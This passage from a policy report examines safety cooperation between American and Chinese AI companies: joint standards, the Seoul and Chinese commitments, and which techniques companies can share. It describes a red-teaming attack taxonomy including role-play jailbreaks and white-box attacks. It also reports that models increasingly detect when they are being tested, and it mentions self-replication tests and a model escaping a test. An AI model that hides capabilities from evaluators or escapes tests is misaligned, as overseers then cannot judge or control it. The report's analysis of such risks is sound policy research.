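Three standards published in 2024 by the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) are the best example of technical work involving large AI companies from both countries. The WDTA is a non-governmental organisation that started in Geneva in April 2023 and says it works under a UN framework. It released two of the standards in April 2024, at a side event of a UN science and technology conference, and the third that September.

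Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic co-chaired the working group with Ken Huang of the Cloud Security Alliance's Greater China branch. But American and Chinese companies did not write the April standards together. The World Digital Technology Academy's *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024) had lead authors from Nvidia, Meta and the US standards agency NIST, among others, but none from a Chinese company. The Chinese companies Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek (speech technology) and Ant Group (the payments company behind Alipay) supplied reviewers, as did Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The academy's *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) had 17 lead authors, all from Ant, and its reviewers included one person each from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta.

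So each side mainly commented on the other's draft. Commenting is useful because a reviewer learns how the drafters think about a problem, but it takes much less negotiation than writing a text together.

The application standard covers products that other companies build on top of a language model, such as a customer-service assistant that searches a company's records. Its checks for developers include whether the database exposes private information and whether an agent can act beyond its task. It does not set tests for the underlying model.

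Ant's standard does test the model. A tester tries to provoke harmful answers with four kinds of attack, which differ in how much the attacker knows. The tester then combines the success rates, using weights that depend on whether the model is closed or open. The standard suggests the weights below.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Weight for a closed model | Weight for an open-weight model |
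|---|---|---:|---:|
| L1, random | Ordinary questions, reworded in bulk | 40% | 40% |
| L2, blind-box | Known tricks, such as role play or disguised requests | 40% | 40% |
| L3, black-box | The model's replies, or attacks that worked on other models | 20% | 10% |
| L4, white-box | The model's own parameters | 0% | 10% |

If *R* is the weighted success rate of the attacks, the model's score is 100 × (1 − *R*). Suppose that a closed model gives harmful answers to 2 percent of L1 attacks, 10 percent of L2 attacks and 30 percent of L3 attacks. Then *R* is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 30, or 10.8 percent, and the score is 89.2. The standard rates scores from 80 to 90 as "good", higher scores as "outstanding", and scores under 60 as "normal", its lowest rating.

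White-box attacks count for only 10 percent of the score, which favors open-weight models. An open model with the same results on the first three attacks would still score 82.2, or "good", if every white-box attack succeeded, even though anyone who downloaded it could reliably get harmful answers from it. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American and Chinese developers would have reason to argue about how much white-box attacks should count.

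The standard also does not define what counts as harmful, which is the hardest question. It gives only examples of risks in an appendix, on the grounds that laws, cultures and uses differ. An American tester could therefore fill the test set with questions about weapons and a Chinese tester with questions about politics, and both could report a score of 90. The companies avoided a dispute by agreeing on how to count failures rather than on what a failure is. Such an agreement is not much help to the governments' incident channel. The score also measures only how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards, not how dangerous the model's abilities are.

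The review may have been light. The list of co-chairs misspells Anthropic as "Anthorphic", and there is an error in the sample sizes. The standard calls for enough test questions to estimate the attack success rate to within a fifth of its value, at 95 percent confidence. It gives a minimum of 643 questions for a success rate of 10 percent, but the usual formula gives about 864. This error matters little, because the standard also requires at least 1,000 questions in total. It matters more for a well-protected model. At a success rate of 1 percent, the standard's own minimum is 7,069 questions, so a test with 1,000 would be far too imprecise to separate two good models.

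On 6 September 2024, Ant, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta to present a third standard at a conference in Shanghai. Chen and Feng's *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu* (2024) reported that experts from Chinese and American technology firms had drafted and reviewed it, along with academic and industry bodies. It covers data leaks, model tampering and suppliers that break the rules. According to Precize's *Large Language Model Security Requirements for Supply Chain*, one of its main tools is a bill of materials listing what went into each model. The standard also calls for continuous monitoring and for "zero trust" systems, which check every request, even those from inside the network. Companies in both countries benefit from these ordinary security practices, whatever they think about runaway AI. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies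 set new standards* called the project a rare collaboration but doubted that it would ease tension between the governments.

There is little evidence that anyone outside the project uses the standards. The only easily found named user is AlipayHK, a Hong Kong payment app, which obtained a certificate under the model-testing standard in March 2025, according to a press release by Ant International. Ant International runs the technology behind the app, and Ant Group's employees wrote the standard, so this is close to a company meeting a standard it wrote itself. In July 2025 the WDTA published a fourth standard, on AI agents, and said pilot certifications were under way in finance and healthcare. The announcement, TechNode Global's *WDTA Sets a New Global Benchmark for Single AI Agent Safety Testing* (2025), named no participants. No leading American developer appears to have published a score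 under any of the standards.

Company engineers from the two countries also meet in older bodies. Some sit on the national delegations that write AI standards at the International Organization for Standardization, which published guidelines on risk management and on machine-learning systems in 2022 and 2023, as the South China Morning Post's *China’s Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia* noted. In 2023, Huawei joined Meta, Google and Microsoft in the PyTorch Foundation, which maintains widely used software for training AI models. Such work shows that rivals can maintain shared tools for years. But PyTorch is useful to Huawei every day, whereas a safety exchange is mostly useful when something would otherwise have gone wrong.

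### The Frontier Model Forum

American developers do much of their joint safety work through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders said a member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. They did not limit membership to any country.

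No Chinese company belongs to the Forum, and there is no public sign that any has asked to join. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot could all argue that they build frontier models. The existing members would judge whether they are committed enough to safety, and a company that releases its strongest models as open weights might struggle to convince them.

The Forum's activities are probably a bigger obstacle to Chinese membership than its formal conditions. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. Some of this information would be useful to a competitor or an attacker. Members also use the Forum to share intelligence on distillation by Chinese developers. A Chinese company would therefore join a group that collects evidence against Chinese companies, and the other members would probably stop speaking freely.

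American developers also have mixed motives. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their services in China and say the United States must protect its lead for national security reasons, yet both call for cooperation with China on safety. These positions are compatible, but a Chinese company could reasonably wonder whether an invitation to cooperate was meant to improve safety or to protect the US lead.

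### Contact in 2025 and 2026

Unofficial talks have become more common since the Geneva meetings. According to ChinaTalk, Concordia AI counts 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant's account from May 2026, described exchanges among think tanks, experts and companies as fairly active even while the official channel was closed.

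The participant found much the same split over AI safety as in the official talks of 2024. Besides chip restrictions, Chinese policymakers and industry figures mostly thought about registering models with regulators, content rules and copyright in training data, while the Americans worried about catastrophes and loss of control. Some Chinese experts asked why the United States should lead the conversation when it had no general federal law on AI. Americans replied that California had passed a law on frontier models and that existing consumer and cybersecurity rules also applied. Several American experts suggested starting with red-teaming, biosecurity assessments or limits on what AI agents may do, none of which would require companies to share their core models.

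People who take part in unofficial (Track 2) talks on AI safety may be too hopeful about what dialogue can achieve. For ChinaTalk, the former diplomat Jay Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 topics for an official dialogue. Seven were former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six worked on Track 2 talks about AI safety. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix security holes in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly everything. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the difference is plausible because the former officials had seen many dialogues fail for reasons unrelated to their subject. AI developers could work on the software topic themselves, since their models find the holes and companies in both countries use the same code.

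Conferences have put staff from US companies in contact with Chinese researchers. In April 2025, Singapore hosted a conference where more than 100 participants agreed on priorities for AI safety research, which they published as the Singapore Consensus. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI attended, while the best-known Chinese participants came from universities and research institutes. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the planners, had welcomed Baidu's entry into the Partnership on AI when he was Baidu's president, but he had since moved to Tsinghua University. He knew how a Chinese technology company works but could no longer make commitments on behalf of one.

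In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety. Drawing on a Politico report, Maxwell (2026) wrote in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that the group also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and that Google DeepMind had taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, and its head of international governance work, Kwan Yee Ng, said they had discussed Chinese research, safety concerns and the possibility of coordinating a slowdown. The visit is a good sign of interest at OpenAI, because staff met the group when they could have just read its newsletter. But Concordia does not build frontier models and cannot say what a Chinese company would agree to.

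Chinese developers have also received foreign visitors. In May 2026 a group of AI experts and writers from the United States and Britain spent nine days visiting DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and other companies. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by a member of the group, described technicians eager to exchange technical knowledge. An unnamed source told The Beijing News that the trip was a chance to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad, and that Chinese firms had more practical experience than the visiting scholars, though not more than OpenAI or Anthropic. By that reasoning, the engineers would have learned more from OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff.

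Two months later, Chinese technology companies declined to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). Observers saw a new approach to technology diplomacy by Beijing. The visit was also badly timed, because the United States was then accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. It is hard to tell whether the companies were avoiding the subject, the dispute or anyone connected with the American government. Engineers from an American developer might have had a better reception, but they would have come from one of the companies in the dispute.

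Of the six main contacts between 2018 and 2026, only the Partnership on AI and the WDTA standards included companies from both countries. This count excludes general standards bodies and talks with private guest lists. In Geneva, in Singapore and at OpenAI's headquarters, American companies mostly met Chinese scholars or Concordia. On the May 2026 tour, Chinese companies met Western experts and writers. There is no public account of safety staff from OpenAI or Anthropic holding talks with their counterparts at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

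Intermediaries can pass on information such as research findings and people's concerns, but they are less useful for mutual assurance, which depends on what a particular company is doing. Ng said that American researchers especially wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies took the risks, and whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. Concordia could only give its impression of how seriously the companies took the risks, whereas a Chinese developer could have described the tests it runs and any release it had delayed.

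## Have the companies made the same promises, and have they kept them?

Companies that rarely meet can still learn about each other from their public promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers agreed to the Seoul Commitments, and 17 Chinese companies signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments that December. The two sets of commitments overlap a good deal, but only the Seoul signatories promised to hold back a model whose dangers they could not reduce. Companies in both countries have failed to keep some of their promises, and the Chinese companies have published much less about their safety work than the US companies.

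### Who signed

Lists of the Seoul signatories differ on how many are Chinese because some companies joined after the summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University archive of AI policy documents, lists the original 16. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The only Chinese company among them is Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which the US government has put on its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled technology. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's official web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 signatories, of which three are Chinese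 (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

Singer reported that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he did not think their absence necessarily showed a lack of interest. Two joined later, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not.

Those three companies did sign the Chinese commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the signatories, some under names that are hard to recognise. DeepSeek appears as Beijing DeepQuest, MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu, and ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Baidu, Huawei, Ant, China Mobile and a subsidiary of China Telecom also signed. Moonshot was not among the 17 signatories. All three Chinese companies in the Seoul group also signed the Chinese commitments, so 34 companies have made at least one of the two sets of promises.

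### The promises compared

The table sets out what each group promised on the main subjects.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external tests for severe and novel threats | Expert tests before each release or update, with priority for reasoning and for uses such as health care, finance and law |
| Transparency | Report capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses; publish a safety framework | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses; tell the public about potential risks |
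| Internal organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Name a leader for safety and security; set up specialised teams |
| Thresholds | Define intolerable risks in advance; do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Data security | No specific promise | Detect poisoned training data; encrypt operational data and control access to it |
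| Infrastructure security | Protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders | Monitor hardware and software; run penetration tests; prepare for incidents |
| Open source | No specific promise | Take "appropriate safety measures" |
| Deadline | Publish the framework by the Paris summit | None |

The promises on transparency match most closely. The Seoul signatories agreed to report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", while the Chinese companies promised clear information about "the model's capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups also said they would manage risks throughout a model's life cycle and use AI to help with society's biggest problems.

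The two groups mean rather different things by red-teaming. Seoul signatories look for severe threats, using both internal and outside testers. The Chinese companies put more weight on whether a model understands, reasons and decides well, including in schools, hospitals and banks. A Chinese developer could keep this promise by checking that its model gives sound medical advice, without checking whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

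The security promises also protect different things. Seoul signatories promised to guard the weights, or trained parameters, of unreleased models. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The Chinese companies made more detailed promises to protect users' data and keep the service secure, but they did not mention weights. Their promise about internal organisation is also more specific, so it is easier to check. An outsider can ask a company to name its safety leader more easily than judge whether a Seoul signatory has assigned "sufficient resources".

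The Chinese commitments cover open source, which the Seoul Commitments omit even though two signatories, Meta and Mistral, had released open-weight models. This is an advantage because so many Chinese models are open-weight. But the companies did not say which measures are appropriate, so almost any precaution would satisfy the wording.

Some gaps in the Chinese text matter less than they seem to. For example, the Seoul signatories promised to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, and the Chinese commitments have no such clause. But Chinese law already requires companies to label AI-generated content, as Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* noted, so a voluntary promise would have added little.

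In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, presented a revised version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The most relevant addition for dialogue is a seventh commitment, to take part in international discussions of AI safety and to exchange experience and best practice in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. Seoul signatories had already promised to "work toward information sharing". Each group has therefore said publicly that it wants to exchange safety knowledge, but neither promised to exchange it with the other.

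The revision also changed the clause on frontier research. In the 2024 version, companies promised to study risks including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The 2025 version replaced this with a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. That brought the commitments closer to Western concerns about weapons and hacking, but removed the wording that came closest to mentioning loss of control.

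### Why the missing thresholds matter

A threshold connects a test result to a decision. Suppose testers find that a new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. A company that has kept the Seoul Commitments will already have said whether it considers this risk intolerable and which safeguards it would add. If no safeguard reduces the risk enough, it must not release the model. A company that signed only the Chinese commitments could run the same test, mention the risk in the model's documentation, and release the model without breaking any promise.

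The difference is greatest for open-weight models. Their developers cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, so they have little left to decide after release.

Thresholds also help a rival predict what a company will do. Zhang and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's term "if-then commitments" for such promises, which require certain protections if a model has a certain capability. Mutual assurance depends on each company knowing which test result would stop the other's release. Without an if-then commitment, an American developer might learn from a Chinese competitor exactly how it tests for biological risks and still not know which result that is.

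Singer suggests that China left out red lines for economic reasons. The government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had damaged confidence, and red lines could have looked too restrictive. Officials may also have seen little need for companies to set their own conditions, because regulators already have a say before release. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. But Zhang and colleagues found that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes, so the assessment is a poor substitute for companies' own red lines.

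In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Chinese framework that also uses thresholds, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets limits for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release. A model crosses one of the biological red lines if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework names existing question sets that developers can use to measure a model's knowledge of the subject.

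The two organisations also tested Chinese and foreign models against these limits and published the results. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that the laboratory used Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute, for some of this work. A Chinese company that wanted thresholds could therefore start from a detailed Chinese framework, with tests that Western developers would recognise. But the laboratory wrote the framework as an example for others, and it does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

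Each company sets its own Seoul thresholds, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about the same model. The thresholds also depend on reliable tests, which are getting harder to run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often detect when they are being tested, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

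Companies can also drop a threshold they have set. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that one company's pause achieves little if its rivals carry on. The policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, feared that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never trigger a response.

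The Seoul Commitments allow signatories to change their approach if they explain why, but Anthropic's change seems hard to reconcile with the promise to stop in extreme cases. It also narrowed the gap between American and Chinese promises by weakening an American one. Anthropic's reason for the change resembles the problem in the stag hunt. A Chinese promise to pause might have made Anthropic's easier to keep, though Anthropic would still have had to worry about its American rivals.

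### Do similar words show a shared understanding?

The most systematic comparison of American and Chinese views uses documents that predate both sets of promises. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These included laws, official guidance, corporate white papers and technical reports on models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them line by line and extracted 430 passages, labelling each by the risk or governance method it discussed.

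The team then rated the overlap on each subject as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
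| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The agreement is strongest on fairly general subjects, such as reliable AI and consulting experts, which few people in either country would oppose. Risk assessments and information disclosure received the lowest grade, although both groups of companies later made promises about them. Views may have converged between April and December 2024, but similar wording could also hide the differences that Siddiqui and colleagues found.

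Two companies could both report that they had tested for chemical risks without having measured the same thing. Both American and Chinese documents mention the risk that AI could help people make chemical weapons. In the American documents, the standard is usually how much a model adds to what someone could already do with the internet. CAICT, however, tested for hazardous chemicals as a kind of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model that repeated a recipe from a public website could fail such a test but add little danger by the American standard, while one that helped a chemist fix a failed experiment could be far more dangerous without producing any forbidden content.

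The study also offers less evidence about companies than its size suggests. It covered 13 Chinese corporate documents but only three American ones, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. Two researchers graded each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not formally measure how consistently its members labelled the passages. The grades are best read as informed judgments about the spring of 2024.

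Singer had called the similarity of the promises a surprising consensus. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objected on more political grounds. It supported dialogue on catastrophic risks, but argued that the Communist Party's goals for AI limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that some of what the Chinese state means by AI safety would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies. For instance, a system that reliably suppresses political criticism could count as safe in Beijing, but an American company would not want to help build it.

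The matching words are still evidence that whoever wrote the Chinese commitments knew the Seoul text, and that a state-guided alliance was willing to endorse commitments on many of the same subjects. A Chinese engineer who wants to discuss red-teaming with a foreign counterpart can point to a promise their own company signed. The wording isn't enough to tell whether the two engineers would call the same result dangerous, but they could find out by each explaining what their company would do after a few difficult test results.

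### Which promises the companies have kept

All signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. This is the easiest of their promises to check because it had a deadline. By the end of that year, 12 of the 17 other signatories had published one, but none of the three Chinese companies had, according to Zhang and colleagues. Three companies are too few to represent the Chinese industry, but these three chose to join an international agreement, so they might have been expected to do better than their Chinese peers.

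Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and a similar New York law takes effect a year later. Zhang and colleagues say that the companies' frameworks informed both laws. This supports the idea that voluntary promises can provide a basis for regulation, although so far this has happened in American states and the European Union rather than between the United States and China.

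Western companies also have a mixed record on earlier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. It scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on those commitments, such as whether the company ran external red-teaming, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent.

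The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies got zero. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and a company has good reason not to publish the details of its security. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of how poorly companies protect their weights.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each scoring at least 60 percent. They started with an advantage, because the Forum admits only companies with a record of safety work and two of the 30 questions were about having a forum for sharing information. Their scores therefore may not show that belonging to a group that discusses safety leads companies to keep more promises.

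Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that sign them, and let the public check the results. The Chinese commitments do poorly on public checking because they have no deadline and require no particular document, which makes it difficult to show that a company has broken them.

Observers disagree even about who has signed which version and what they have disclosed. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the revised commitments of July 2025, while Zhang and colleagues reported that five new companies had signed. A reader commented beneath the Elmgren article that it was highly misleading. The reader said that the revision was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that same month how they were carrying out the original promises. DeepSeek's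 absence is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest in safety.

Concordia AI found in 2026 that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluations with at least one release over a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted models instead of companies and got a far lower figure. It found published safety results for 31 (3.6 percent) of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those 31 models had results available by launch. Both findings can be true because Concordia counts a company that publishes results for one model a year, even if it releases dozens of others without them.

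The 3.6 percent figure probably makes Chinese companies look worse than they now are, because it covers almost four years before they made their promises in December 2024. SemiAnalysis also gave no equivalent figure for American companies. A more worrying result is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of hacking, biological risks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports with some of their major models.

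AI agents show a similar difference, though American companies also leave out a lot of safety information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents and asked the developers for corrections. Half of the agents had a published safety or trust framework, but only one of the five from companies incorporated in China did. The index looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing in 135 of 240 cases. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with all eight, while Moonshot's had one. Most of the 30 agents were American, so Chinese companies account for only part of the missing information.

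Z.ai, the Chinese exception in the index, was one of the three companies that had not published the framework promised in Seoul. Both findings can be true because Staufer and colleagues accepted general policies on responsible AI, whereas the Seoul signatories promised a document that would set thresholds for severe risks and say when they would withhold a model.

Chinese companies that publish few safety results may still test their models. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and for self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, but it did not release the results. Chinese companies must also test models before launch to satisfy regulators. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority. Such companies may see the regulator as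 the main audience for their results, which would make the results useless to a foreign developer that wants reassurance.

Several people also told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions leave Chinese companies with less computing power for safety tests. That could explain why a company tests less thoroughly, but not why it has failed to publish a framework, since writing one takes staff time and hardly any computing power.

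The state can also limit disclosure. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, all of which it said were already public. It later removed the list and said future findings would appear in state databases, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

CAICT has begun to fill part of the gap. In November 2025 it reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two high-risk. In 2026 it invited companies to register their models for a broader set of safety assessments and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If the published results name the models and describe the tests, foreign developers could learn more from them than from the commitments.

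Independent graders have found serious weaknesses in companies from both countries. In December 2025, a panel of experts graded leading developers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. No company received a B, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received grades in the D range. None of those three had a public safety framework, although the reviewers praised China's binding rules on content labels and incident reports. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Each had signed one of the two sets of commitments.

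Chinese companies nevertheless took some practical steps in 2026. In the autumn, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance had set up a new safety department, and Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for hacking. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that thirteen Chinese companies had also signed separate commitments on AI agents, in an effort led by the same industry alliance. The staged release is probably the most useful precedent, because a company that delays part of a release gives up some commercial advantage. American developers would learn more from it if Z.ai explained which test results had made it cautious and whether similar results would delay its next model.

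## What can companies tell each other without giving away secrets or dangerous knowledge?

If Z.ai explained which test results had made it cautious about GLM-5.3, it would also reveal something about what the model can do. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024), who both worked at the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described two dangers in unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese. Participants might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal capabilities of their own side's existing systems that their government would rather keep quiet.

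Companies can avoid most of the risk of revealing secrets or dangerous knowledge by discussing procedures, definitions and incidents. Tests for weapons-related abilities are much harder to discuss safely, but they are close to the subjects experts most want the two countries to discuss.

### How safety work leaks capability

A test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability. To find out how well a model hacks, testers write realistic tasks and a method for scoring the attempts. A developer could improve a model's hacking by training it on the same tasks and rewarding it for high scores. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives hacking tests as an example of a safety tool that a developer could repurpose in this way. Even without training on the tasks, a developer could use them to measure its progress.

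Good testers also try to draw out a model's best performance, because a test that underestimates a model can make it seem safer than it is. This is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts or extra training. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and that some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models. A company that taught a competitor its best elicitation techniques could therefore be giving away improvements to its product.

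Methods for making models safer have the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that rate higher. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful, and RAND noted that it works just as well for teaching Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally is slower to help a rival build more capable models. It mainly helps people judge whether a model is safe, but its findings have occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers short of advanced chips.

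A safety method can also encourage people to take more risks. RAND compares this to seatbelts and brakes, which let a driver go faster. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American officials saw a reason not to share such technology with Pakistan, because they feared that Pakistan would keep better-controlled weapons at higher readiness. A more controllable Chinese model might similarly enter military systems sooner, while it is still unreliable.

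Companies can reveal what their models can do without sharing any technical details. Guest and Williams warn that if a developer mentions it has started red-teaming for a particular dangerous capability, listeners may conclude that its models could plausibly have it. A sudden increase in precautions suggests the same. This complicates mutual assurance, because evidence that a rival is being careful is often also evidence of what it has built.

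How much a company gives away depends on what the other side already knows. RAND expects that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American techniques eventually, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter. American companies may have little lead left in some kinds of testing. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had found the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to his own company's. Two laboratories that already run similar tests can compare them while giving away relatively little.

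### Sheehan's rule of thumb

Sheehan offers a rough rule for deciding which techniques to share. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If a technical exchange looks too risky, he would shift the conversation to broader approaches to testing.

The principle is sensible, but both numbers are hard to measure because they depend on the test. Suppose a new method lowers the share of harmful requests a model answers in one test from 4 percent to 3 percent. The model is 25 percent safer by that test, but a cleverer set of attacks might show no improvement. The measured capability gain can vary too, since a method might add 2 percent to a model's score on exam questions and far more to its success on long tasks.

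Companies may also object to a capability gain that a government would accept. Sheehan was considering national security, but a developer also has to think about its customers. If a model that was 2 percent more capable scored 2 percent higher in the Arena ranking, sharing one technique that produced such a gain could close most of the 2.7 percent American lead there.

The developer that invented a technique would normally measure both numbers, and if it wanted to keep the technique to itself, it could choose a test that showed a large gain in capability. It also would not know how much the technique would help the recipient's models, which matters most. Open weights partly solve these problems. An American developer, or the government's testers at CAISI, could download a Chinese open-weight model, apply the technique and measure both numbers before deciding whether to share it. Chinese developers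 could not do the same with a closed American model.

Even accurate numbers on how much a technique reduces failures would not account for people using the model more because it fails less often. If a technique cuts failures per task by 25 percent but people then use the model for a third more tasks, the total number of failures stays the same (0.75 × 4/3 = 1). If use grows by more than a third, the total rises.

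Simple arithmetic suggests that Sheehan's ratio would remain favourable even if companies shared many techniques over a long exchange. Ten techniques that each made a model 2 percent more capable would together make it about 22 percent more capable. If each one also removed a quarter of the remaining failures, only about 6 percent of the original failures would be left. These figures aren't forecasts, because real techniques overlap.

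The rule does not cover the second danger that Guest and Williams described. It would easily allow a company to tell a competitor that a model had escaped from a test, because the warning adds nothing to the competitor's technology. But the warning reveals a good deal about the sender's model. Before sending one, a company has to consider both what the recipient could build with it and what they could infer from it.

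### Topics from safest to riskiest

Guest and Williams grouped lower-risk topics by theme but did not rank them. The table lists the main ones roughly in order of how much non-public detail a useful conversation would need, with some riskier topics added at the end.

| Topic | What companies could discuss | What they should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and institutions | Lessons from regulation; red lines; when to publish risky research | Little, if they keep to public information |
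| Company procedures | Who can delay a release; when to bring in outside testers; how a safety framework works in practice | Unannounced changes that would reveal a new capability |
| Incident standards | Definitions, categories and forms for reporting | Details of incidents that are still under investigation |
| Causes of accidents | Published research; ways in which a system could go wrong | Findings from unreleased models |
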